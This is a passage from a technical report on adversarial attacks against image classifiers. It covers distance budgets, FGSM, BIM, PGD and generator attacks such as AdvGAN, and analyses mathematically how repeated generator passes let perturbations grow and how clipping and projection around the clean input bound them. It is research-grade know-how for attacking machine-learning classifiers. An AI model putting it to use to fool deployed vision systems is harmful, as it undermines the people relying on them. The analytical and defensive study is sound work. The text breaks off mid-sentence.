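# Growing perturbations in repeated generative adversarial attacks, and how limits on distance to the original input contain them

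## Adversarial perturbations, distance budgets and learned generators

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier label it incorrectly. An attacker can compute this change separately for each input, or train a second neural network, called a perturbation generator, to produce a suitable change for any input. Generators are fast, and an attacker can run one repeatedly on its own output to try to strengthen the attack. The changes can then add up until the result is far from the original, a problem that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) named "perturbation escalation" in *PAR-AdvGAN*. How far the result drifts depends on how the attack measures and limits distance from the original. Most of the tools for measuring and limiting this distance date from 2014 to 2019.

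### Distance from the clean input

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) start from a clean input x₀, which the classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is an input that a person cannot tell apart from x₀ but that the classifier labels wrongly. Random noise is a poor way to find one. Classifiers err far more often on adversarial examples than on noisy inputs, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

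An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns the label the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that succeed. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model often fools another. An attacker with no access to a system can therefore build the attack on their own model and then use it against that system.

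A success rate means little without a distance beside it. When Kurakin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the simplest attack they tried pushed the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, but it had also wrecked the images so badly that people could not recognise them either. Attacks therefore work under a budget, ε (epsilon), the largest distance from the clean input that the attacker may use:

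‖x_adv − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single length. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms in common use. L₀ counts the changed pixels, L₂ is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Of these, only L₂ and L∞ matter for generators.

An image of four grey pixels might have the values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40) on a scale of 0 to 1, and an altered copy might have (0.53, 0.20, 0.76, 0.40). The difference is (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). Its L₂ norm is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and its L∞ norm is 0.04. If the attacker instead shifts all four pixels by 0.04, the L∞ norm is still 0.04, but the L₂ norm rises to 0.08.

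An L∞ budget of ε over n values permits an L₂ distance of up to ε√n, so the gap between the two norms grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so an L∞ budget of 0.01 permits an L₂ distance of about 5.2. Budgets also depend on the pixel scale, so a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale is about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale. Neither norm matches human vision particularly well. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

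### Gradient attacks: FGSM, BIM and PGD

The older way of making a perturbation uses the classifier's gradient. In training, the gradient of the loss J (a number that is high when the classifier is wrong) is used to adjust the network's weights. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss.

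Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x₀ + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x₀, y))

Here y is the correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. They attribute the success of this crude rule to neural networks behaving in a largely linear way. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ distance stays at ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%.

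FGSM raises no question of accumulation. It takes one step of a length that the attacker chose beforehand.

Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the step. Their basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the result after every step:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

The clip works pixel by pixel. If X is the pixel's value in the clean image and X′ is its proposed new value, the clipped value is min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}. Suppose the clean pixel is 100 and ε is 8, so the permitted window runs from 92 to 108. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of α = 1, and their rule gives ten steps for this budget. Ten upward steps would take the pixel to 110, but the clip stops it at 108. The window stays centred on the clean pixel and does not move with xₜ, so the attack must keep a copy of the clean image throughout.

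In their tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but improved little until ε passed 32. BIM produced better adversarial images at every budget below 48, with finer changes that left the content of the picture intact. So repetition helps gradient attacks, at least when the total perturbation is limited.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) states the same idea in more general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define a set S of allowed perturbations and write the update as

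xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where L is the classifier's loss and θ its weights. (Their formula prints the gradient without a step index; the version here follows BIM and takes it at the current point.) The symbol Π stands for projection: if the step has left the allowed region around the clean input, the attack moves the point to the nearest one inside. For an L∞ budget that is the same operation as BIM's clip, and it is what makes the budget a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from random points inside the region. They ran 100,000 such starts for each of five images, and the final losses for any one image came out close together. They took this as evidence that an attack relying on gradients alone would not do much better than PGD.

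A distance budget can also take the form of a penalty, which discourages distortion without forbidding it. Carlini and Wagner recount that the first published attack on neural networks, by Szegedy and colleagues, began as the constrained problem of finding the nearest image that receives the wrong label. Because this was hard to solve directly, Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised c · ‖x₀ − x′‖₂² plus the classifier's loss on the wrong label, and searched for the constant c that gave the closest adversarial image. The penalty worked well here because the attacker could tune c separately for each image.

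### Generators that need one forward pass

All these attacks need the classifier's gradient for every input, and the iterative ones need it many times per input. A learned generator needs gradients only during training. After that, it produces an adversarial example in one forward pass.

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained generators with a two-part loss. One part rewards changing the classifier's output to a chosen class. The other, weighted by β, penalizes the L₂ distance between the generator's output and its input, so a lower β favors fooling the classifier over preserving the image. When they lowered β from 0.010 to 0.001 for one design on MNIST, success rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits became less faithful to the originals. The attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. One of their networks succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the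 classifier it had trained on, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, an attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. Its generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) of the same shape. The sum x + G(x) then goes to the classifier under attack and to a discriminator, which scores how much an image looks like real data. Training uses three losses.

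The GAN loss concerns realism. With Disc(·) for the discriminator's score between 0 and 1, it is the average over training images of

log Disc(x) + log(1 − Disc(x + G(x)))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity, by scoring clean images high and perturbed ones low, and adjusts the generator to lower it. (For stability the experiments used a squared-error variant.)

For a target class t, the adversarial loss is the classifier's loss on the pair (x + G(x), t), which is low when the classifier assigns the perturbed image to class t. For an untargeted attack, the generator instead maximises the classifier's loss on the true class. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a version from Carlini and Wagner that compares the score of class t with the highest score among the other classes. This loss falls to zero once t is ahead, and increasing the lead does not reduce it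 further.

The hinge loss concerns size:

L_hinge = average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The attacker chooses c. With c = 3, a perturbation of norm 2.5 has a hinge loss of 0, and one of norm 4 has a hinge loss of 1. The full objective is the adversarial loss plus α times the GAN loss plus β times the hinge loss, so a perturbation with a norm above c can still lower the total if it fools the classifier. Xiao and colleagues call the hinge loss "soft" for this reason. It is also averaged over the training images and is not applied after training.

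Their experiments used L∞ bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A soft penalty on the L₂ norm cannot enforce these bounds, so another step, such as clipping, presumably enforced them.

The full objective reached a success rate of 98.3% on MNIST under the 0.3 bound. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator, which left the hinge and the adversarial loss, and to 86.2% with a plain L₂ penalty in place of the hinge, which is roughly the loss of Baluja and Fischer. The last drop makes sense because a plain penalty applies to any perturbation, while the hinge penalizes only those larger than c, but the comparison covers a single dataset.

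AdvGAN's main selling point was speed. Xiao and colleagues reported that it generated 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack, excluding the time to train the generator. On 100 high-resolution photographs, with an L∞ bound of 0.01, every attack succeeded. Paid workers asked to pick the more realistic image in each pair chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The attack was much less successful against classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Its success rates against them on MNIST were between 5.6% and 18.7%, though it still beat FGSM in all but one of the MNIST comparisons.

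To attack a classifier whose internals are hidden, Xiao and colleagues trained a local copy on the classifier's answers and attacked the copy. With a copy trained only on clean images, the attack succeeded 10.3% of the time against one CIFAR-10 network. Success rose to 78.5% when they kept retraining the copy on the generator's perturbed images as well. This suggests that a copy that imitates a classifier on clean images can still classify perturbed ones differently.

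*AdvGAN++*, a 2019 successor to AdvGAN by Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, feeds the generator a random noise vector and latent features, which are the activations of a late layer in the classifier under attack. The generator outputs a whole image, and an L₂ loss penalises its distance from the clean image. The attack's success rate on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers rose from 94.7% to 97.2% on one network and from 99.3% to 99.92% on another. These gains are small, and the attacker now needs part of the classifier at attack time as well as during training.

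A learned generator can also have a hard limit on the size of its perturbations. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues multiply the generator's output by min(1, ε/‖G(x)‖), which shrinks any perturbation larger than ε to size ε and leaves smaller ones unchanged. They also point out that Baluja and Fischer's networks have no fixed bound on the size of the change.

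### Running the generator again

AdvGAN as published perturbs an input once. The clean image x₀ goes in, x₁ = x₀ + G(x₀) comes out, and the attack is over. Since a pass costs almost nothing, an attacker whose first attempt failed might well feed x₁ back in and compute x₂ = x₁ + G(x₁), then x₃, and so on. The total distortion Dₜ, the distance between xₜ and x₀, is then the norm of a sum:

Dₜ = ‖G(x₀) + G(x₁) + … + G(xₜ₋₁)‖

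AdvGAN's hinge loss applies to each perturbation separately and has no term for their sum over repeated attacks. During training, the generator received only clean images.

Baluja and Fischer tried something similar in 2017. They passed 1,000 MNIST images through ten networks in series, each with a different target digit and each taking the previous network's output as its input. All ten attacks succeeded for 741 of the images, against 283 when each network worked on the clean image separately. But the digits faded along the chain, and by the ninth transformation most were severely degraded and usually unrecognisable. Each network had been trained to keep its output close to its own input, which from the second network onwards was no longer the clean image. The ten networks had different targets and output whole images rather than perturbations. The result therefore does not settle whether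 the perturbations from a single generator G, run repeatedly on its own output, cancel, level off, or keep moving the image further from x₀.

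## Why repeated application makes perturbations grow

Zhang and colleagues write that the perturbation grows rapidly when AdvGAN is applied repeatedly because the method "treats each iterated example as an independent instance" and neglects its relation to the original clean image, x₀. They also say that AdvGAN does not constrain the distance between the images it generates and x₀. To address these problems, their own design gives the generator x₀ as a second input, trains it on partly altered images, and penalises distance from x₀.

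"Independent instance" means that the generator receives only x₁ on the second pass. If two different clean images lead to the same x₁, the generator outputs the same second perturbation for both, even though that perturbation may move the image back towards one original and away from the other.

AdvGAN's hinge loss penalizes the norm of each perturbation separately, so it penalizes distance from the clean image x₀ only on the first pass. On the second pass, it penalizes the norm of G(x₁), which is the distance from x₁. With a hinge threshold of c = 5, two perturbations of norm 5 each have a hinge loss of zero, while x₂ may lie 10 away from x₀. Zhang and colleagues can therefore credit the loss with keeping AdvGAN's images close to the originals after one pass and still complain that repeated passes lack constraints.

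BIM's gradient at xₜ also contains no separate information about x₀ apart from the correct label, and only the clip keeps the image close to the original. So the missing distance limit is probably the more serious of the two faults identified.

There is little direct evidence that perturbations grow with each pass. Zhang and colleagues cite an appendix figure captioned as a schematic diagram, and they give no table of AdvGAN's distortion after one, two and three passes. The three perturbation rates they list for AdvGAN against each classifier (8.41, 9.88 and 10.26 for Inception-v3) come from separate budget settings of 10, 14 and 18, not from successive passes. They are also unclear about whether AdvGAN iterates. In the introduction, they describe it as a single-iteration method and say only that growing perturbations "may be" the reason for its weakness, but their later diagnosis treats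 it as if it already iterated. They do not say how many passes such a run had, or whether anything clipped the image between passes.

### How the steps add up

The argument that perturbations grow therefore rests mostly on arithmetic, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues work out. The derivations below are original to this report and need only the update rule xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + G(xₜ₋₁).

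Write Pₜ for the step perturbation G(xₜ₋₁). The square of the total distortion D_T, measured in the L₂ norm, is then

D_T² = (‖P₁‖² + … + ‖P_T‖²) + 2 · (sum of ⟨Pᵢ, Pⱼ⟩ over all pairs i < j)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two perturbations entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when two steps point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other. The squared step sizes are never negative, so only opposing steps can reduce the total.

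The cosine of the angle between two steps measures their agreement, from 1 for parallel steps to −1 for opposite ones. If all steps have the same norm s, and every pair has the same cosine ρ, the formula becomes

D_T = s · √(T + T(T − 1)ρ)

With s = 5, the total distortion develops as follows.

| Relation between steps | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel (ρ = 1) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
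| Partly aligned (ρ = 0.5) | 5 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 37.1 |
| Weakly aligned (ρ = 0.1) | 5 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| At right angles (ρ = 0) | 5 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Each step reverses the one before | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Even weak alignment between steps eventually makes the distortion grow in proportion to the number of passes. For any fixed positive ρ, the distortion is close to sT√ρ when T is large. At ρ = 0.1, it eventually grows about a third as fast as it would with parallel steps. When the steps are at right angles, growth slows with each pass because the total distortion increases only with √T.

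Unrelated steps do not cancel either, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost exactly at right angles. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, the cosine between two such directions is typically around 0.002 in magnitude. A generator whose outputs were unrelated from pass to pass would therefore follow the right-angle row of the table.

If the image is at distance D from x₀, a step of norm s brings it closer only when the cosine between the step and the displacement so far is below −s/(2D). After one step of norm 5, a second step of norm 5 must therefore make an angle of more than 120 degrees with the first. At a distance of 20, the same step size requires an angle of more than about 97 degrees, but a random step in so many dimensions has practically no chance of meeting even that requirement. The image would move closer only if steps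 were systematically directed back towards x₀, and the generator has no access to x₀.

Direction matters even less for the L∞ norm, which records only the largest change to any value. If a generator moved every value by the full ε on each of ten passes, with random signs, about 520 of the 268,203 values would move the same way every time. As long as the pixel scale leaves room for these changes, the L∞ distance would be 10ε, the same as if all the steps were parallel, even though the L₂ distance would have grown only by a factor of √10. Full-size changes are plausible, because Poursaeed and colleagues found that when they trained a generator under an L∞ limit to produce one fixed pattern for all images, the pattern used the largest permitted change at each pixel.

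### When the steps themselves get larger

The table uses a constant step size. But Zhang and colleagues write that the generator "continuously increases the perturbations", which suggests that later steps may also be larger than earlier ones. How much larger depends on how sensitive the generator's output is to changes in its input.

Suppose that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input, so that for any two images x and x′

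‖G(x) − G(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that the first perturbation has norm c. By the time the image has reached distance Dₜ₋₁ from x₀, the generator's output can differ from its first output by at most L · Dₜ₋₁, so the next step has norm at most c + L · Dₜ₋₁. Adding this step to the distance already covered gives

Dₜ ≤ (1 + L) · Dₜ₋₁ + c

Starting from D₀ = 0 and applying the inequality T times gives

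D_T ≤ c · ((1 + L)^T − 1) / L

With c = 5 and L = 0.5, the limits after one, two and three passes are 5, 12.5 and 23.75. Three parallel steps of constant size 5 would reach only 15, so the other 8.75 comes from growth in the step size. As L approaches zero, the formula approaches cT, the linear growth of a generator that adds the same perturbation every time.

This is an upper bound, and on its own it does not show that the distortion grows at all. The same assumption also gives a lower bound for the second pass, however. The second perturbation can differ from the first by at most Lc, and two identical perturbations would have brought the image to 2c, so

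D₂ ≥ (2 − L) · c

With c = 5 and L = 0.5, the image must be between 7.5 and 12.5 away from x₀ after two passes. Whenever L is below 1, the second pass always increases the distortion. To return exactly to the clean image, the second perturbation would have to be the reverse of the first. The generator's output would then have to change at least twice as much as its input did, which requires L to be at least 2.

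The same c and L are compatible with quite different behaviour over repeated passes. If a generator moves every image halfway towards a fixed picture a, and the clean image x₀ is at distance 10 from a, then the first step has norm 5 and L is 0.5. The distances from x₀ after the first three passes are 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and they level off at 10. If the generator instead moves every image away from a by half of its current distance, the first step's norm and L are unchanged, but the distances are 5, 12.5 and 23.75, which is exactly the upper bound. So repeated application does not necessarily push an image ever further from the original. Pixel limits also end the growth eventually, because two images of 268,203 values on a scale of 0 to 1 can be at most about 518 apart in L₂ distance.

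None of the published work discussed here on AdvGAN or its successors reports L for a trained generator. If L is large, the lower bound disappears and the upper bound is too loose to be useful. At L = 10, the upper bound allows a distortion of 60 after two passes.

### Similar outputs for different images

Some published evidence supports the idea that generators react only mildly to their input, which would align the steps. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one very small, fixed perturbation can make a classifier mislabel most natural images. A generator could therefore ignore its input and still succeed much of the time. Such a generator has L = 0, and each application would add the same pattern, giving distortions of exactly 5, 10 and 15 in the example above.

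Training may not lead a generator to this solution. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators that take an image as input and can produce a different perturbation for each one. They observed that in untargeted attacks the generator "converges to simple patterns" that change the classifier's prediction for most images. The perturbations still contained features of the individual images, so they were not constant.

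The success rates of fixed and image-specific perturbations give a rough idea of how much image-specific features contribute. At an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, a single fixed pattern changed the prediction of the classifier VGG-16 for 83.7% of images, compared with 80.8% for perturbations made for each image. On VGG-19, the rates were 80.1% and 84.1%. A generator therefore had little to gain from adapting to its input on these two networks. Adapting helped more on Inception-v3, where the fixed pattern reached 82.7% and the image-specific perturbations 98.3%. The gap was wider still for targeted attacks on Inception-v3: averaged over ten classes, a fixed pattern produced the chosen label for 52.0% of images, and image-specific perturbations did so for 89.1%. These rates measure success and give little direct evidence of how similar two perturbations are.

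In experiments on ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer found that networks that output only a perturbation, as AdvGAN's generator does, placed approximately the same perturbation in the same position on every image, often along an edge or in a corner. One of them, trained to make a classifier label images as soccer balls, drew part of a ball in the lower left corner of each picture. Networks that output a whole new image altered different images in very different ways. The repeated perturbations seem close to parallel, but the evidence consists of example images, without a measured cosine. Baluja and Fischer also trained these networks for only a tenth of a pass through the training set, and longer training might have produced more varied perturbations.

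The closest thing to a measurement is in *Regional Homogeneity* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2019). They trained a small network to turn the classifier's gradient for an image into a modified gradient, from which they computed the perturbation. Although training used each image's own gradient, the output became nearly the same for every image. To find out why, they compared the size of the signals at four points inside the network. The signal that carried the input was very small compared with the rest when they trained the network on 5,000 or 45,000 images, but the output still depended on the input when they trained it on four.

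They also ran the trained network with zeros in place of the image's gradient. This changed the attack's performance greatly when the network had been trained on four images, but the difference shrank as they added training images. Li and colleagues attribute the shrinking difference to under-fitting, in which a network with too few parameters to fit each image separately learns one answer for all of them. They deliberately encouraged this by using a network with only 12 parameters plus two for each region of the image. A full-size generator has far more parameters, so their explanation may not apply to AdvGAN.

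Repeated application gives the generator an altered copy of a photograph it has already processed, and this copy is much closer to the original than an unrelated photograph would be. If the values of two unrelated photographs differ by about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, their L₂ distance is about 155. A perturbation with an L∞ budget of 0.01 moves an image by at most about 5.2. If a generator outputs similar patterns for images that are 155 apart, it seems likely to do so for images that are 5 apart.

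But even small distances can cause problems. An adversarial perturbation is designed to be a small change with a large effect on a classifier, and it might have a large effect on a generator too. The risk is most obvious for AdvGAN++, whose generator works from the classifier's internal features, which the first perturbation disrupts. In an untargeted attack, the second pass could also undo the first. If the first pass changes the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog", a generator that responds to the image as the classifier does might treat x₁ as a dog and push it away from that class, possibly back towards "cat". This is less of a worry in a targeted attack, because every pass pushes towards the same class.

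Steps seem more likely to align at least weakly than to cancel, especially for generators that output a perturbation. Anyone with a trained AdvGAN could easily test this by running it for several passes without clipping and recording the norm of each step and the cosines between steps.

### Inputs that differ from the training images

A second reason to expect perturbations to grow is that AdvGAN trains only on clean images. In an untargeted attack, the classifier initially labels almost every training image correctly, so almost every image needs a perturbation to change its label. Training therefore includes almost no images that are best left unchanged. If x₁ already fools the classifier, the generator will probably still add another perturbation of roughly the usual size.

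The hinge loss does not guarantee the size of that perturbation either, because it lowers the average excess over c on clean images, and x₁ is not a clean image. If training against the discriminator made altered images statistically indistinguishable from clean ones, the generator's typical step on x₁ would be no larger than on x₀, and the same would hold on later passes. Growing steps would then be unlikely, although steps of ordinary size could still add up. If the altered images remain distinguishable, their perturbations could be larger or smaller than usual.

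Baluja and Fischer ran a chain of ten networks on handwritten digits, which shows one effect of attacking images that other networks had already modified. They had trained each network to make the classifier rank its target digit first and keep the previous top digit second. In the chain, this ranking broke down. They explain that training had taught the networks to preserve the original digit but not the faint changes made by an earlier network, so a later network could erase those changes. They suggested training on such images but left this for future work.

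So later steps can erase part of what earlier steps did without bringing the image back to the original. In the same chain, each network weakened the original digit and added only a few new pixels. A later network could remove those pixels without restoring the strokes that had disappeared.

A more recent attack suggests that the mismatch between training and use makes image attacks with many steps less successful. In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained image-generating model to shift a photograph into a slightly altered intermediate state. A fine-tuned copy of that model then moves it, over a series of steps, to an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. They train the copy on images that its own earlier steps produce. They also tried training it on photographs with random noise added, and this version performed worst. They explain that the noisy images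 stay the same while the network changes, so even a little training makes the inputs it receives in use differ from those it trained on. The comparison measures the attack's success, and Dual-Flow clips its final image to a fixed distance from the original, so the result does not show whether unfamiliar inputs also make a generator's steps larger.

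## What hard limits guarantee about total distortion

Unlike AdvGAN's soft hinge loss, a hard limit holds whatever the generator outputs. An attacker can impose one by capping each step, clipping to the valid pixel range, projecting onto a region around the clean input x₀, or dividing the distortion budget ε among the steps. Only the last two keep the total distortion within ε.

### A cap on each step

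Suppose that every step perturbation Pₜ has norm at most c. By the triangle inequality, T steps cannot cover more distance than the sum of their lengths, so

D_T ≤ ‖P₁‖ + … + ‖P_T‖ ≤ T · c

If each of T steps has length at most c, the total distortion is at most T · c, in any norm and for any generator. Steps of length c in the same direction reach this bound exactly. The cap rules out compounding growth, in which each step is longer than the one before, but it still allows the total to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

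If the generator runs only once, the cap on its perturbation is also the cap on total distortion. Poursaeed and colleagues scaled down any perturbation larger than ε, then clipped the altered image to the valid range. Their limits on the 0–255 scale were 2,000 in L₂ and 10 in L∞. An L₂ norm of 2,000 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image changes each value by only about 5.2, which is below the L∞ limit.

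Their results also show why a per-step cap is a poor basis for comparing one pass with several. When they raised the L∞ limit from 7 to 10 and then to 13, the share of images for which VGG-16's prediction changed rose from 66.9% to 80.8% and then 88.5%. A generator with a cap of 7 per step can move a pixel by 14 in two passes, so the extra distortion alone may explain any increase in the success rate after the second pass.

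Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023), in *OMG-ATTACK*, fix the size of the perturbation exactly. Their generator takes an image and random noise η, and trains against a discriminator so that its altered images resemble the original data. They measure size with the L₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Dividing this by the number of values n gives the average change, which they rescale to a budget b:

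P = b · G(x, η) / (‖G(x, η)‖₁ / n)

If the generator outputs (0.2, 0, −0.6, 0) for an image of four pixels, the average absolute change is 0.2. With b = 0.025, the perturbation becomes (0.025, 0, −0.075, 0), so one pixel changes by three times b. Bar Tal and colleagues wanted to allow this so that the generator could concentrate its changes in the regions that matter most. When they tried an L∞ limit, training did not converge because the discriminator could always recognise the altered images.

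This rescaling shrinks large outputs but also enlarges small ones. This is harmless in a single pass, which is how Bar Tal and colleagues used it. But a repeated attack would add a full-sized perturbation on every pass, even to an image that already fooled the classifier.

An L₁ budget is also hard to compare with an L∞ budget. Bar Tal and colleagues gave every attack the same numerical budget on each dataset (0.015 on traffic signs, for example), although most of the attacks they compared with their own, OMG-ATTACK, used L∞. If the average absolute change is b, the root-mean-square change is at least b, while an L∞ limit of b keeps the root-mean-square change at or below b. Before clipping to the pixel range, OMG-ATTACK therefore has at least as much L₂ distortion as its L∞ rivals. Bar Tal and colleagues found that the average squared change differed by less than 10% between methods, but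 they concede that the comparison may not be entirely balanced and that people could easily see some of the changes to handwritten digits. Against the classifiers used in training, OMG-ATTACK succeeded on 67.5% of traffic signs and AdvGAN on 20.3%, but on photographs of birds OMG-ATTACK succeeded on 47.0% and AdvGAN on 75.1%. These rates are at best rough evidence about the two kinds of budget, since the generators also differ in design and training.

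### Clipping to the valid pixel range

Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 255, so attacks on images usually clip their output to this range. On the 0–1 scale, a clean pixel of value v can move by at most the larger of v and 1 − v, which is always at least 0.5. If x₀ is a uniformly mid-grey image of 268,203 values, the attacked image could end up about 259 away from it in L₂ distance, with every pixel black or white. Clipping therefore limits the total distortion, but far too loosely to preserve the picture.

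Clipping to the range, however, never moves an image further from x₀, because every clean value already lies inside the range. An attacker can therefore clip after applying any other limit without breaking that limit. Clipping may leave part of the budget unused, though. For example, if OMG-ATTACK's generator brightens a white pixel, the clip removes the change, and the average change falls below b.

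### Projection around the clean input

Projection around x₀ works on the displacement of the proposed new image from the clean input, d = xₜ₋₁ + Pₜ − x₀. For an L∞ budget, *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) uses BIM's clip without the pixel range:

xₜ = x₀ + max(−ε, min(ε, d))

For an L₂ budget, the nearest permitted point lies on the straight line back to x₀, so the attack scales the whole displacement:

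xₜ = x₀ + d · min(1, ε/‖d‖₂)

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses this L₂ rescaling in its version of PGD and then clips the image to the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling the displacement (6, 8), which has an L₂ norm of 10, to meet an L₂ budget of 5 halves it to (3, 4). An L∞ budget of 5 instead caps each coordinate at 5, giving (5, 5), which has an L₂ norm of about 7.1.

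After each projection, the image is within ε of the original input x₀, no matter how many steps came before. This holds whatever direction the steps take and however sensitive the generator is to its input.

A step can even be longer than the budget. Hoki Kim's *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library whose settings Zhang and colleagues followed, includes a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255. The attack starts from a random point up to 8/255 away from the clean image, so without projection a pixel could end up 18/255 from its original value. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also starts PGD from a random point, and projects onto the region around the original image after each of its 20 steps.

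An attacker could instead project only once, after the last step, and the final image would still satisfy the budget. But the intermediate images could then move far from x₀, giving the generator inputs less like its training data.

### Projecting around the wrong point

Centring the region on the previous image, xₜ₋₁, instead of on x₀ is an easy mistake. Suppose a clean pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8, and the generator pushes the pixel up by 8 at every step. If the attack projects around x₀, the permitted window stays at 92 to 108, and the pixel stops at 108. If it projects around xₜ₋₁, the window moves to 100 to 116 and then to 108 to 124, so the pixel reaches 108, 116 and 124. After three steps the total distortion is three times the budget, although no single step exceeds it. In general, the total can reach T · ε, as with a cap of ε on each step.

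A programmer could make this mistake by putting a one-pass attack inside a loop. The original code treats its input as the clean image, which is correct only on the first pass. Three runs of Poursaeed and colleagues' generator, each with an L∞ limit of 10, could change a pixel by 30.

Published formulas are not always clear about the centre either. The general definition in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* centres the region on the point being projected, so projection would never move any point, but the surrounding text makes clear that the region is centred on zero. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses one symbol for both the clean pixel and its proposed new value, which Kurakin and colleagues wrote separately as X and X′. These are probably notation errors that did not affect the experiments.

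PAR-AdvGAN's formula is more ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues write the update as clip(xₜ₋₁ + Pₜ) without giving the clip's range or centre. The clip could refer to the pixel range, to a region around x₀ or to a region around xₜ₋₁, and only a region around x₀ would keep the total distortion within a fixed limit. Projection around x₀ is plausible because they list an eps setting of 16 for their attack on Inception-v3 and the attacks in *Torchattacks* project around the original image, but this does not establish it. Anyone with the final images could check by measuring their largest pixel difference from x₀.

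### What an L∞ limit leaves open

Even a correct L∞ projection limits only the largest change to any value. With a budget of 16, a pixel that the generator pushes up by 10 at each step is 10, 16 and 16 above its clean value after the first three steps. The L∞ distance stops growing once it reaches 16 at the second step, but other pixels may still be able to move further from their clean values.

Suppose the generator pushes half of the values by 10 per step and the other half by 2, always in the same direction. The distortion then changes as follows, where the root-mean-square change is the L₂ distance divided by √n.

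| Step | Largest change | Average change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 13 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The average and L₂ distortion can keep rising after the L∞ distortion has reached its limit ε, until nearly all the pixels are at that limit. The L₂ distance can therefore grow to at most ε√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For an image of 268,203 values and ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, this maximum is about 8,286.

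The figures for PAR-AdvGAN fit this pattern. With eps set to 16, its perturbation rate on Inception-v3 was 8.29 after one step, 9.27 after two and 9.95 after three. Zhang and colleagues give no formula for this rate, but it is probably some average of the change per pixel on the 0–255 scale, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full limit unless the pixel range prevents it, and its rate was 8.79 with a limit of 9. BIM's rate was only 8.46 with a limit of 17, so an attack can take many steps under an L∞ limit and still use only about half of it on average.

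If this reading is right, PAR-AdvGAN's images still had plenty of room to change after three steps. The second step added 0.99 to the rate and the third added 0.68. Growth could have slowed because more pixels were reaching the limit, or because later steps were smaller or less aligned with earlier ones. Counting the pixels at the limit after each step would help distinguish these explanations.

An L₂ limit has the opposite weakness of allowing very large changes to a few pixels. On the 0–1 scale, an L₂ limit of 5.2 allows an attack to switch 27 values from 0 to 1 if the rest of the image stays unchanged.

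### Dividing the budget among the steps

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, list two ways for an iterative attack to meet its budget. It can clip each result to within ε of the clean input, or it can simply take steps of size ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Their own momentum attack takes the second route. It keeps a running total g of past gradients, with less weight on older ones, to make the direction of successive steps more stable. It then updates the image by

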